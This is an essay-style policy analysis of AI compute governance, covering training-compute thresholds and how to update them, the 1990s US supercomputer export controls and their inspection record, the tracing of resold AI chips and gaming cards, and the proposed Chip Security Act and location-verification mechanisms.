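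On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

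Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold, the opposite of Anthropic's advice for California. They reasoned that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, though they called the evidence very uncertain. That holds if efficiency grows threefold a year, but not if it grows sixfold. They had acknowledged that the threshold might have to come down if efficiency grew faster than compute. Kaplan's disclosure now makes their advice look wrong, at least if the threshold is meant to identify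 the most capable models. However, the EU's AI Office can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

Other single measures have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that later training can improve a model greatly without changing this figure. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o1.

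### How to update a threshold

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to set fixed review dates. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027 and annually after that, but the legislature still has to act on them. A year is also a long time between reviews if efficiency grows sixfold in that period. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, each of which would have to allow for frontier training compute doubling before the next. They warn that developers could time their projects around the reviews and choose what to disclose beforehand.

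Delegation allows faster updates because an agency can change the threshold without new legislation. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Erben and colleagues lean towards delegation to a dedicated body that assesses the technology continuously. Such a body needs expert staff. Companies may also find it hard to plan if the threshold can change at any time, so Erben and colleagues also consider a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies.

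An agency can also use its power for reasons that have little to do with drift. BIS's January 2026 rule, which took effect on the day of publication without a public comment period, made it easier to sell powerful chips to China. The rule followed from a change in trade and security policy, not because the chips had become less useful for AI.

A third method sets the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold then adjusts automatically and keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so the regulator may not know the largest run, and a company could influence the threshold by disclosing or withholding its own figures. Smaller models that use better techniques would also escape regulation.

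A threshold that rises with the largest training runs works poorly against a fixed danger. If those runs grew 4.5-fold a year for two years, the threshold would rise about 20-fold. With efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year, the best unregulated model would then be as capable as one trained at the start of the period with 180 to 730 times the original threshold. The same problem applies to hardware. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a hidden cluster of any given size is a shrinking share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

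Indexing a chip threshold to consumer products would protect gamers more reliably than fixing it. The US repeatedly raised its export control thresholds for supercomputers for a similar reason. Suppose BIS had set the limit at 1.2 times the TPP of the fastest gaming card. The limit would have been 6,342 after the RTX 4090 and 8,045 after the RTX 5090. The first figure would have exempted the A100 immediately, and the second would have exempted the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia could also raise the limit for its other products by releasing a faster gaming card. The index is only safe if the rule also includes a fixed limit on memory or bandwidth.

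The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of banned research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Thirty days may be long enough to stop a known training run, but it is probably too short to move thousands of newly covered clusters into monitored buildings. The treaty gives governments 120 days to do that when it first takes effect. A veto would also restore the old limit just after the emergency had made that limit's weakness widely known. A government that expected its rival to gain more from the old limit might approve a change it would otherwise oppose, or demand something in return for its vote.

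All of these methods require a workable threshold. If efficiency keeps growing, the cluster limit eventually falls to a single gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think trying would be morally undesirable.

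## The earlier case of supercomputer export controls

US officials faced much the same problem between about 1990 and 2006, when they restricted exports of high-performance computers, including supercomputers. Officials kept raising the thresholds as ordinary machines caught up. The episode produced a careful study of controllability, meaning whether a government can keep a class of hardware under control at all, and an unusually good record of how many inspections a law required and how many took place.

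### From 195 to 190,000

The thresholds used a score called composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it was a peak speed that officials could work out from the hardware's specifications. The formula multiplied a processor's speed by

1/3 + (word length in bits ÷ 96)

so a 64-bit operation counted fully and a 32-bit operation counted two thirds as much. Under TPP it counts half as much.

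MTOPS also gave less credit for additional processors, whereas TPP adds up chips at full value. *Export Controls* (November 1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives manufacturers' figures for the Intel Pentium III Xeon. One processor scored 1,283 MTOPS, and each further processor in the same computer added 1,100.

The early thresholds in the table come from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government. The later ones come from GAO. The first two rows define a supercomputer under an agreement with Japan. The others show when an exporter needed a licence to export to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

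| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (from January 2000) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 (from August 2000) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. In practice, officials set them according to manufacturers' plans. They based the threshold of 12,300 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) on a computer with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000, that Intel expected to score 12,251. They set the 28,000 MTOPS threshold just above the score of a 26,000 MTOPS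 machine due in early 2001. An RTX 5090 would score tens of millions of MTOPS.

Johnson, a GAO official, objected to this method in Senate testimony (*Export Controls*, 2000) because the government relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce, not on what they had sold. GAO also found the justification for the next increase inadequate (*Export Controls*, 2001).

### The Power Mac and the PlayStation

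Apple began selling the Power Mac G4 in the autumn of 1999. In a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer, Apple claimed that the US government had classified the machine as a weapon. Many people still repeat the claim.

GAO lists the 400-megahertz G4 processor in Apple's computer at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 threshold. Above that threshold, exporters needed a licence only for military buyers in about 50 countries, and had to give ten days' notice for civilian buyers there. Apple needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan. AMD's Athlon, an ordinary PC processor, had also crossed the threshold, at 2,130 MTOPS. In January 2000 the military threshold rose to 6,500, which put the G4 below it again after about five months above it.

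Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 in April 2000, a few weeks after the console went on sale there. News reports said officials worried that its graphics hardware could help guide missiles. Sony still launched the console in the United States and Europe that autumn. The idea that a games console could do serious computing had some basis, since researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 of them into a small supercomputer in 2003. But it was unrealistic to control a product that eventually sold more than 150 million units.

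### Two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argue that export controls on computers rest on three premises. Some problems important to national security must require fast computers, some hostile countries must be capable of working on those problems, and something about the machines must make it possible to control them. From these premises they derive a range for the threshold:

lower bound < threshold < upper bound

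The lower bound for a control threshold is the performance of the most powerful computer that is too widespread to control or that countries of concern already have. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding application of concern that requires more than the lower bound. If no such application remains, no threshold makes sense.

For mid-1995, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield applications, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The range between the lower bound and these applications was narrow, and they expected it to close. They forecast that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

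The civilian threshold of January 1996 was 7,000 MTOPS, at the top of the study's range, while the military threshold was 2,000 MTOPS, far below the bottom of that range. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, later confirmed the study's prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

The upper bound can also move because, as Goodman and colleagues note, better algorithms and software reduce the computing power needed for a problem of a given size. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many military applications, but few were at once extremely important, within a hostile country's reach and impossible without controllable hardware.

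A year later the president's report to Congress effectively abandoned the upper bound. It said that computers at every level of performance had significant military uses. By then the only reason for setting the threshold at a particular level was that officials thought they couldn't control anything slower.

### What makes hardware controllable

Goodman and colleagues treat controllability as a matter of degree. Hardware is controllable if officials and manufacturers can keep track of it at a cost people will tolerate, which depends on how dangerous they think the hardware is. The next table applies their factors to a gaming card and to a standard server with eight H100s. The last factor, vendor support, comes up in both studies.

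| Factor | Why it matters | RTX 5090 | Eight-chip H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small machines are easy to move | Fits in a backpack; up to 575 watts | About 130 kg; up to 10 kilowatts |
| Entry price | Cheap machines have more buyers | $1,999 list, about $5,000 in September 2026 | About $240,000 for the chips alone |
| Units in the field | Nobody can follow tens of thousands of machines | Unknown, but sold worldwide | Probably well over 100,000 |
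| Sales channels | Dealers may not tell the maker who the buyer is | Shops and online sellers | Server makers, their resellers and some direct sales |
| Upgrades | Owners can exceed the threshold without anyone noticing | Owner adds more cards | Owner links more servers, with a fast network |
| Age | Owners resell old machines | On sale since January 2025 | Chip dates from 2022 |
| Vendor support | Service staff see how customers use a machine | Not needed | Common, but not essential |

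The gaming card scores poorly on every factor except age, and the server scores worse than one might expect. Manufacturers told Goodman and colleagues that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. According to the study, universities and company departments can buy a machine on their own authority if it costs less than about $500,000, or roughly $1 million today. An H100 server costs much less than that. The study classed Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers as uncontrollable when there were only several thousand of them, sold partly through dealers, and it would probably have classed the H100 server the same way.

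But the study would have done better to count owners instead of machines. Nvidia said in 2025 that the four largest US cloud companies had bought 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation in the previous year. Those chips would fill more than 160,000 servers, but four companies are still easier to monitor than 5,000 people with one gaming card each. These servers' weight and power consumption also limit where anyone can run them.

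The word "uncontrollable" should also be treated with some suspicion, because the computer industry stood to benefit from it. In 1999 the Defense Department told GAO that manufacturers would produce computers with four and eight processors in the millions, but the industry forecast it had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. The president's report said that customers could add processors without the manufacturer's help, but three of the largest sellers of eight-processor machines told GAO that customers had to come back to them first.

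GAO asked the Commerce Department to define the term. The department's answer, which Johnson quotes, lists the volume of sales, the type of processor and how easily foreign users could assemble and maintain the machines. The answer contains no numbers, so an official could have used it to defend almost any threshold.

### 390 checks due, 104 made

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers. The following year, several were shipped without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress responded in November 1997 through the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the government of sales to about 50 countries of computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The Commerce Department had to check every such machine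 after shipment.

The advance notices blocked some exports. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1999), agencies objected to 101 of 938 proposed exports in the first 13 months. Only 16 of the 101 then received a licence. Six were refused one, and the other 79 applications were returned without a decision, which also blocked the sale. In some cases the exporter withdrew and sold a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

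The checks after shipment went less well. These are the results for computers exported in the law's first year:

| Destination | Checks due | Made | Not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Fifteen other countries | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Inspectors completed 27 percent of the required checks overall and 52 percent outside China. In China, the obstacle was mainly getting permission rather than finding the machines. China didn't allow checks on 105 computers that arrived before a June 1998 agreement. Another 82 arrived later but without the Chinese end-user certificate that the agreement required, because exporters didn't yet have to get one under US rules.

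Of the other 99 missing checks, 90 were planned or waiting for embassy staff. Seven turned out to be unnecessary, for example because the exporter had cancelled the sale. Commerce was still investigating the last two, which involved computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user. All 104 completed checks were favourable, and the official results left out the only suspected diversion.

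Even the June 1998 agreement gave the inspectors little power. Johnson reports that China treated US requests for checks as non-binding, insisted that its own ministries carry them out, and let US officials attend only if invited. China allowed no checks once a computer had been in the country for six months.

Inspectors who got in recorded the computer's serial number and location, looked for upgrades and asked who had remote access. These checks could show that the computer was where it should be, but not what it was doing. Energy Department officials told GAO that users can easily conceal what they run. Finding out would have required experts to go through the computer's internal data, which is expensive and intrusive.

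The Commerce Department warned that checking every machine would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen. The department was surely right about the trend. When the president raised the export control limits in July 1999, the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for checks stayed the same, so on a literal reading a US official had to visit any school in Cairo that bought a Power Mac G4. Exports of one popular model could have required more visits than all exports in the first year did.

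Checks on a wider range of goods were rarer still. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covers all licensed exports with both civilian and military uses. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the department completed checks on 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, or 6 percent. Three quarters of the officials who made checks said they lacked technical training in key technologies. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions.

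### Clusters and the change of measure

A buyer could also avoid the thresholds by linking slower computers. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that nobody could control such clusters, but they did not use them to set the lower bound, because the networks between the machines were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters therefore did well on jobs that split into independent parts but often did badly on others, such as weather prediction.

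Five years later, GAO was more critical. *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time. It called the whole control system ineffective because the system controlled individual machines. The MTOPS score slightly overstates the clusters' performance because it ignores slow networks, and experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. But GAO's main point was correct, and it applies equally to a chip threshold that exempts gaming cards.

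In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second):

APP = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the type used in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The new threshold for countries such as China was 0.75, which a computer without vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second. The lower weight reduced the score of machines built from mass-market processors, but it didn't stop anyone from linking those processors together. In June 2006, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* found that the government still hadn't fully answered the questions that the 1998 act required it to address.

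The 2006 measure is a poor gauge of AI hardware because it is based on 64-bit operations. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI models run on 16 bits or fewer. An RTX 5090 performs only about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so with the lower weight it would score about 0.5, below the 2006 threshold. An H100, at up to 67 trillion, would score about 20. By this measure, the H100 is roughly 40 times as powerful as the gaming card, compared with 2.4 times by TPP.

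### How far the comparison holds

AI chips come from far fewer factories than the computers of the 1990s did, which is a common reply to this comparison. That would help a government register chips at the factory, but not trace them after they are sold. The earlier market was also concentrated. GAO found in 1999 that US companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for mid-range and high-end computers. The only global competitors were three companies in Japan, which had export controls too. Officials still lost control of the machines after the sale, through dealers, resellers and buyers who assembled their own. The RTX 5090 comes from one designer and one chip manufacturer, but anyone can buy it in a shop.

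Gaming cards may not set the lower bound for controls aimed at China, because the IAPS study projected that China's own AI chips would provide far more computing power than a stockpile of gaming cards. The cards matter more for a small group that has no other source of computing power.

The bigger difference is in the upper bound. In the 1990s both bounds moved, but officials mainly had to keep up with the lower one. They could raise the threshold each time and give up a few more military applications. With AI, the computation needed for a given capability falls so quickly that the upper bound may move faster. Suppose a dangerous training run needs G times as much computing power as people can gather without control. If uncontrollable hardware improves by a factor of a each year and training methods by a factor of b, the gap closes after

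t = ln G ÷ ln (a × b) years

If the gap is a factor of 100 and uncontrollable hardware improves by 11 percent a year, as Nvidia's top gaming cards do, the gap would last 44 years with no progress in training methods. It would last 3.8 years if training methods improved threefold each year, and 2.4 years if they improved sixfold. If the danger lies in having the best model rather than in reaching a fixed capability, the upper bound rises with the frontier and the gap may never close.

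A regulator worried about a fixed capability can't raise the threshold as officials did in the 1990s. But training a large AI model still takes many chips, whereas a single computer was enough for many of the military applications that worried those officials. The regulator can therefore apply a threshold to clusters, as long as someone knows who has the chips.

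## Resale and the chips already sold

Most records of who holds a chip, such as export licences, shop receipts and shipment figures, cover only the first sale. Data-centre chips can work for seven years or more, and many change owners in that time.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A cloud company in the United States might buy an 80-gigabyte A100 made in 2021, in the version that plugs into an ordinary computer. A few years later, it might sell the chip to a broker, who sells it to a hobbyist. The table shows what paperwork would exist for the chip's history.

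| Step | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Test results and serial number | Nvidia and its suppliers, mostly for their own use |
| Distributor | Invoice, usually with the serial number | The distributor, for tax and warranty claims |
| First owner | Inventory of machines and where they are | The cloud company, for its accounts |
| Broker | Purchase and sale invoices | The broker, for tax |
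| Private buyer | An online order, or nothing | Nobody has to |
| Scrap | Weight of the electronic waste | The recycler, if the chip reaches one |

No government holds the full record of a chip's sales. An investigator would have to ask each company in turn for its records, and would get no further than the first cash sale. If the chip crosses a border, US export rules require the exporter to keep records, but generally for only five years. An A100 exported in 2021 could easily still be in use after that period ends.

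Online marketplaces know a little more. A US law makes them verify the identity of anyone who makes at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year, but it counts only new or unused goods. In the European Union, platforms report sellers to the tax authorities if they make 30 sales or earn more than €2,000 in a year, including from used goods. These reports give totals but no serial numbers.

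Serial numbers can be unreliable because they usually identify the card rather than the chip soldered onto it, which provides the computing power. Chinese workshops that recondition gaming cards sometimes move the chip and its memory to a new board, so the number in a registry could end up on a discarded board with no chip. A more reliable registry would use an identifier stored inside the chip, though a buyer can't read it without powering up the chip.

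### How long chips last

Cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years but often use it for longer. Microsoft, for example, rented out Nvidia's V100, a 2017 data-centre chip, from 2018 until September 2025.

Heavy use also breaks chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost each year if every fault were permanent, but a restart or repair fixes some of them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that one workshop in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, so an auditor who writes off broken chips will miss some that return to use.

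Old chips become cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. By 2025 a used V100 cost a few hundred dollars or less, compared with around $10,000 new, though a used 80-gigabyte A100 still sold for thousands. Nvidia sold the V100 for data centres, but its TPP of 2,000 and performance density of about 2.5 leave it outside 3A090 under the 2023 text. Yet 41 V100s with 32 gigabytes each would together exceed the draft treaty's memory limit.

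Nobody publishes a count of the retired data-centre chips that reach the used market. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023. If they serve six years, those chips would be retired in 2028 and 2029. Some owners will keep them running longer while computing power is scarce, and others will scrap them, but the used market could well receive more than a million a year by the end of the decade.

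Untracked resale has already happened with gaming cards. Jon Peddie Research estimated that cryptocurrency miners and speculators bought about 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021. In September 2022 the Ethereum network stopped using graphics cards for mining, and many miners sold theirs to private buyers, with no registry recording where the cards went.

### Made, minus destroyed, minus located

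An auditor can estimate how many chips are missing with simple accounting:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips located = chips unaccounted for

Suppose manufacturers have made a million chips of one model, recyclers have certified the destruction of 100,000, and auditors have located 880,000:

1,000,000 − 100,000 − 880,000 = 20,000

The number of missing chips is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors can change it a lot. If records show 1 million chips produced and 980,000 accounted for, 20,000 appear to be missing. But if the production figure is 1 percent too high, 10,000 of those never existed. If owners threw away 15,000 chips without a certificate, only 5,000 are really missing. If someone forged certificates for 15,000 chips that still work, the true figure is 35,000, which for H100s would be enough for more than 2,000 groups of 16.

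The production figure is probably the easiest to get right, because manufacturers have serial numbers. Outsiders must rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's, which includes chips without a known owner. The destruction figure is the weakest. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* found that only 22.3 percent of the world's electronic waste in 2022 was documented as properly recycled.

For gaming cards, unrecorded scrap alone would make the calculation too inaccurate to reveal a real stockpile of a few thousand cards. If people discard 5 percent of about 180 million cards each year without reporting it, the number of discarded cards still on the registry grows by 9 million a year. At the average of 0.06 H100-equivalents per card, that adds 540,000 H100-equivalents a year to the registry's overcount.

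Small failures also add up along the chain. If each transfer is recorded with probability p, and a lost chip never turns up again, the share that auditors can still trace after n transfers is p^n. The A100 in the example goes through five transfers, counting the last one to the scrapyard:

| Transfers recorded | Chips still traceable after five |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% |
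| 80% | 33% |

This is too pessimistic if later owners register chips that an earlier owner failed to report. Let e be the chance that a transfer loses a known chip, and f the chance that a transfer brings a lost chip back into the registry. After many transfers, the lost share settles at

e ÷ (e + f)

With e at 2 percent and f at 50 percent, just under 4 percent of the chips are lost at any time. Making late registration easy and free of penalties may therefore help more than trying to find the last few unreported sales.

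Both formulas assume that errors are accidental, but a smuggler would choose the step with the worst records, which is nearly always a sale by a private owner.

### The draft treaty's registers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a rule for each term in the accounting identity. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared facility. Each government would send the treaty's technical body a register of its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

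Chips could move within the 90 days, so governments would also give 14 days' notice before any chip moves. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until an approved process destroyed them and produced a certificate. Nobody could sell parts from them without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to encourage owners to hand them in.

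For large data centres, this would work much better than anything that exists today. A chip could be removed from the records only with a certificate, so an owner would gain nothing by reporting a working chip as dead.

The weak point is the single "loose" chip outside any covered cluster. Governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A buyer could therefore buy one used H100 from each of 17 sellers, which would be enough to create a covered cluster, without any sale exceeding that threshold.

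Scher and colleagues considered making owners register every such chip and sale. They decided against it because they expect few loose H100-equivalents to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters, and because whistleblowers might report new ones. The first reason is plausible for H100s now, since most are in large data centres. It will become less plausible when those data centres start selling them, and it was never true of gaming cards. Consumers own 10.7 million H100-equivalents on the middle estimate, nearly 670,000 times the cluster limit, and almost all of that is loose.

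The draft also contradicts itself on this point. The clauses on transfers and destruction apply to "AI chips" in general and don't exempt small holdings. Read literally, they would require a student to give two weeks' notice and get international approval before selling a gaming card to a flatmate, and wouldn't let the student throw away a dead one without supervision. The drafters make clear in their notes that they don't want this. They could add an exemption for small sales, but a patient buyer could then openly build up a large holding through many small purchases.

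### Why follow chips and not buildings?

Scher and Thiergart argue against relying only on monitoring data centres, at least between rival governments, even though this would avoid the problem of resale. They think a state could hide a site with 5,000 chips. Such a site needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Chips also get more efficient each year, so the same computing power becomes harder to spot from its electricity use.

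Inspecting data centres would also waste effort. More than 80 percent of their electricity went to work other than AI, and some house secret government networks that no state would willingly open. An inspector who got in would still have to look for AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, so tracking could begin there.

The supply-chain argument is a good one for tracking new chips, which come from a few factories, but it is weaker for chips already on the used market, which has thousands of brokers and private sellers. Scher and Thiergart mention monitoring resale but base their argument on the supply chain. They would monitor both chips and data centres under a treaty, but accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for a government that only wants to regulate its own companies. Monitoring data centres also seems better for gaming cards, because a large collection of cards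 in one building is easier to find than the individual sales that supplied it.

### A form at the checkout

Some American shops have started keeping their own records. In October 2026, the retailer Micro Center required a customer in California to sign a declaration before buying a computer with an RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*. The form asks for the buyer's name, address and photo ID, and asks who will use the product, where they will install it and what for. The buyer also promises that it won't leave the United States.

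The form reportedly doesn't include the card's serial number. If customs officers found an RTX 5090 in a shipment to Hong Kong, they couldn't use the form to match the card to a buyer, though the shop might have the number in its sales system. The form also doesn't cover the next owner. A buyer who sincerely promises to keep the card at home can sell it a year later to somebody who signs nothing. Tom's Hardware mentions anecdotal reports of people who buy used RTX 5090s in bulk, test them with equipment built into their cars and pay in cash.

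Micro Center hasn't explained why it introduced the form. The form resembles the checks in guidance that BIS published in May 2025. BIS listed warning signs that a buyer may divert advanced chips and told sellers to find out who the end user is. The guidance isn't a law, but a seller who ignores warning signs can be liable for an illegal export. A signed promise therefore gives the shop some protection, even if it does little to stop smuggling.

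In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people behind a small California company, ALX Solutions, with exporting Nvidia hardware to China without licences, allegedly including RTX 4090 gaming cards as well as H100s. Prosecutors cited shipping papers and bank records, and described at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia and payments from Hong Kong and mainland China. A registry might have exposed the scheme earlier, but only if someone had noticed that the buyer on record no longer had the cards.

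### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some chips traceable after export. By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard. Her sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

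*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act that one of its sponsors offered to the House in June, is the best available guide to the details. It would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The term includes software that reports a chip's location, regular on-site audits, and a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.

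| Chip | Would the June text require a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| New H100 sent to Malaysia | Yes |
| H100 already in Malaysia, sold to another company there | Apparently yes, at the resale |
| H100 already in Malaysia, kept by the same owner for the same use | No |
| H100 resold inside the United States | No |
| RTX 5090 anywhere | No |

The resale rule is the most useful part of the act for old chips. US export law defines a transfer within a country as a change of end user or end use there, so the rule could apply to a chip that left the United States years before the act. However, someone would have to report the sale, and a seller could avoid the rule by not reporting it. For chips that stay with the same owner abroad, the Commerce Department could still verify who has them and where they are.

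The June text excludes gaming cards because it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. The Senate bill as introduced, published on the US government site GovInfo, was broader and covered any chip in class 3A090, which includes the RTX 4090 and 5090. Before a December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country should be tagged, but the June text would leave out most graphics cards that people buy.

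The department could also keep a record of each exported product, with its location and current user. This would be the closest thing to a chip registry in US law, but Huizenga makes it optional. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because a later treaty could use it. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the act provides for "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips out first.

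Rehman also complains that the bill would take effect too slowly. If the president signs it at the end of 2026, the basic requirement would start by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman was reading a March 2026 House committee version, which required companies to report chips that fail a location check. The June text only allows the department to require such reports. If the final bill keeps that wording, the department might never learn that a chip had stopped responding to location checks.

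### Adding tracking to old chips

Old chips would be easier to follow if they could report where they are. The simplest method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the answer sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 300 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Another device near the server could then answer in its place, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem.

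*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, rates the software version of this method as feasible in the near term, along with chip registries. It cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions that resist serious tampering still need research.

The H100 already has the secure circuits this method needs. Nvidia introduced them for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. The A100 and gaming cards lack an equivalent. On November 30, ahead of legislation, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show a chip's location in US government audits, according to Eastland. An industry group that includes Nvidia had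 earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Firmware, the basic software inside a device, could make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a first working version would take three months to develop and a more robust one six. If an inspector found that chips were missing, the regulator would stop issuing licences for them. According to the paper, the firmware should be simpler than the mining limiter Nvidia added to gaming cards in 2021, because it wouldn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. But that limiter failed, and the paper's estimate doesn't cover how long the new firmware would resist attempts to bypass it.

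Stronger protection takes longer. In a 2024 report from the think tank CNAS, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed building the controls into chips. Ansari gives that report's estimate as 18 months to 4 years of development, plus another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues, citing the same report, give two to five years for protection against a state that cheats in secret, with weaker options available in months.

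These estimates are mostly about new chips. For old ones, Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take only one to two years, "if chips are already being tracked". Scher and Thiergart are similarly hopeful about a secure processor that technicians would attach to existing chips, and think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. (Scher is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent support.)

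The condition about tracking matters more than the number of years. Technicians have to find a chip before they can fit a device to it, and a private owner can ignore a firmware update if the card works without it. Retrofitting could therefore keep known chips from disappearing, but it wouldn't find the ones that already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that every year of delay adds to the problem because manufacturers keep selling chips without these mechanisms.

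### Cars and guns

Governments already register millions of privately owned objects that people resell, such as cars. Car registration works fairly well because nearly everyone involved has a reason to take part. In Britain, a seller who doesn't report the sale can receive the next owner's fines. The buyer needs the papers to tax the car, and the police can read its number plate from the road. In the government's 2023 roadside survey, fewer than 2 percent of vehicles in traffic were untaxed.

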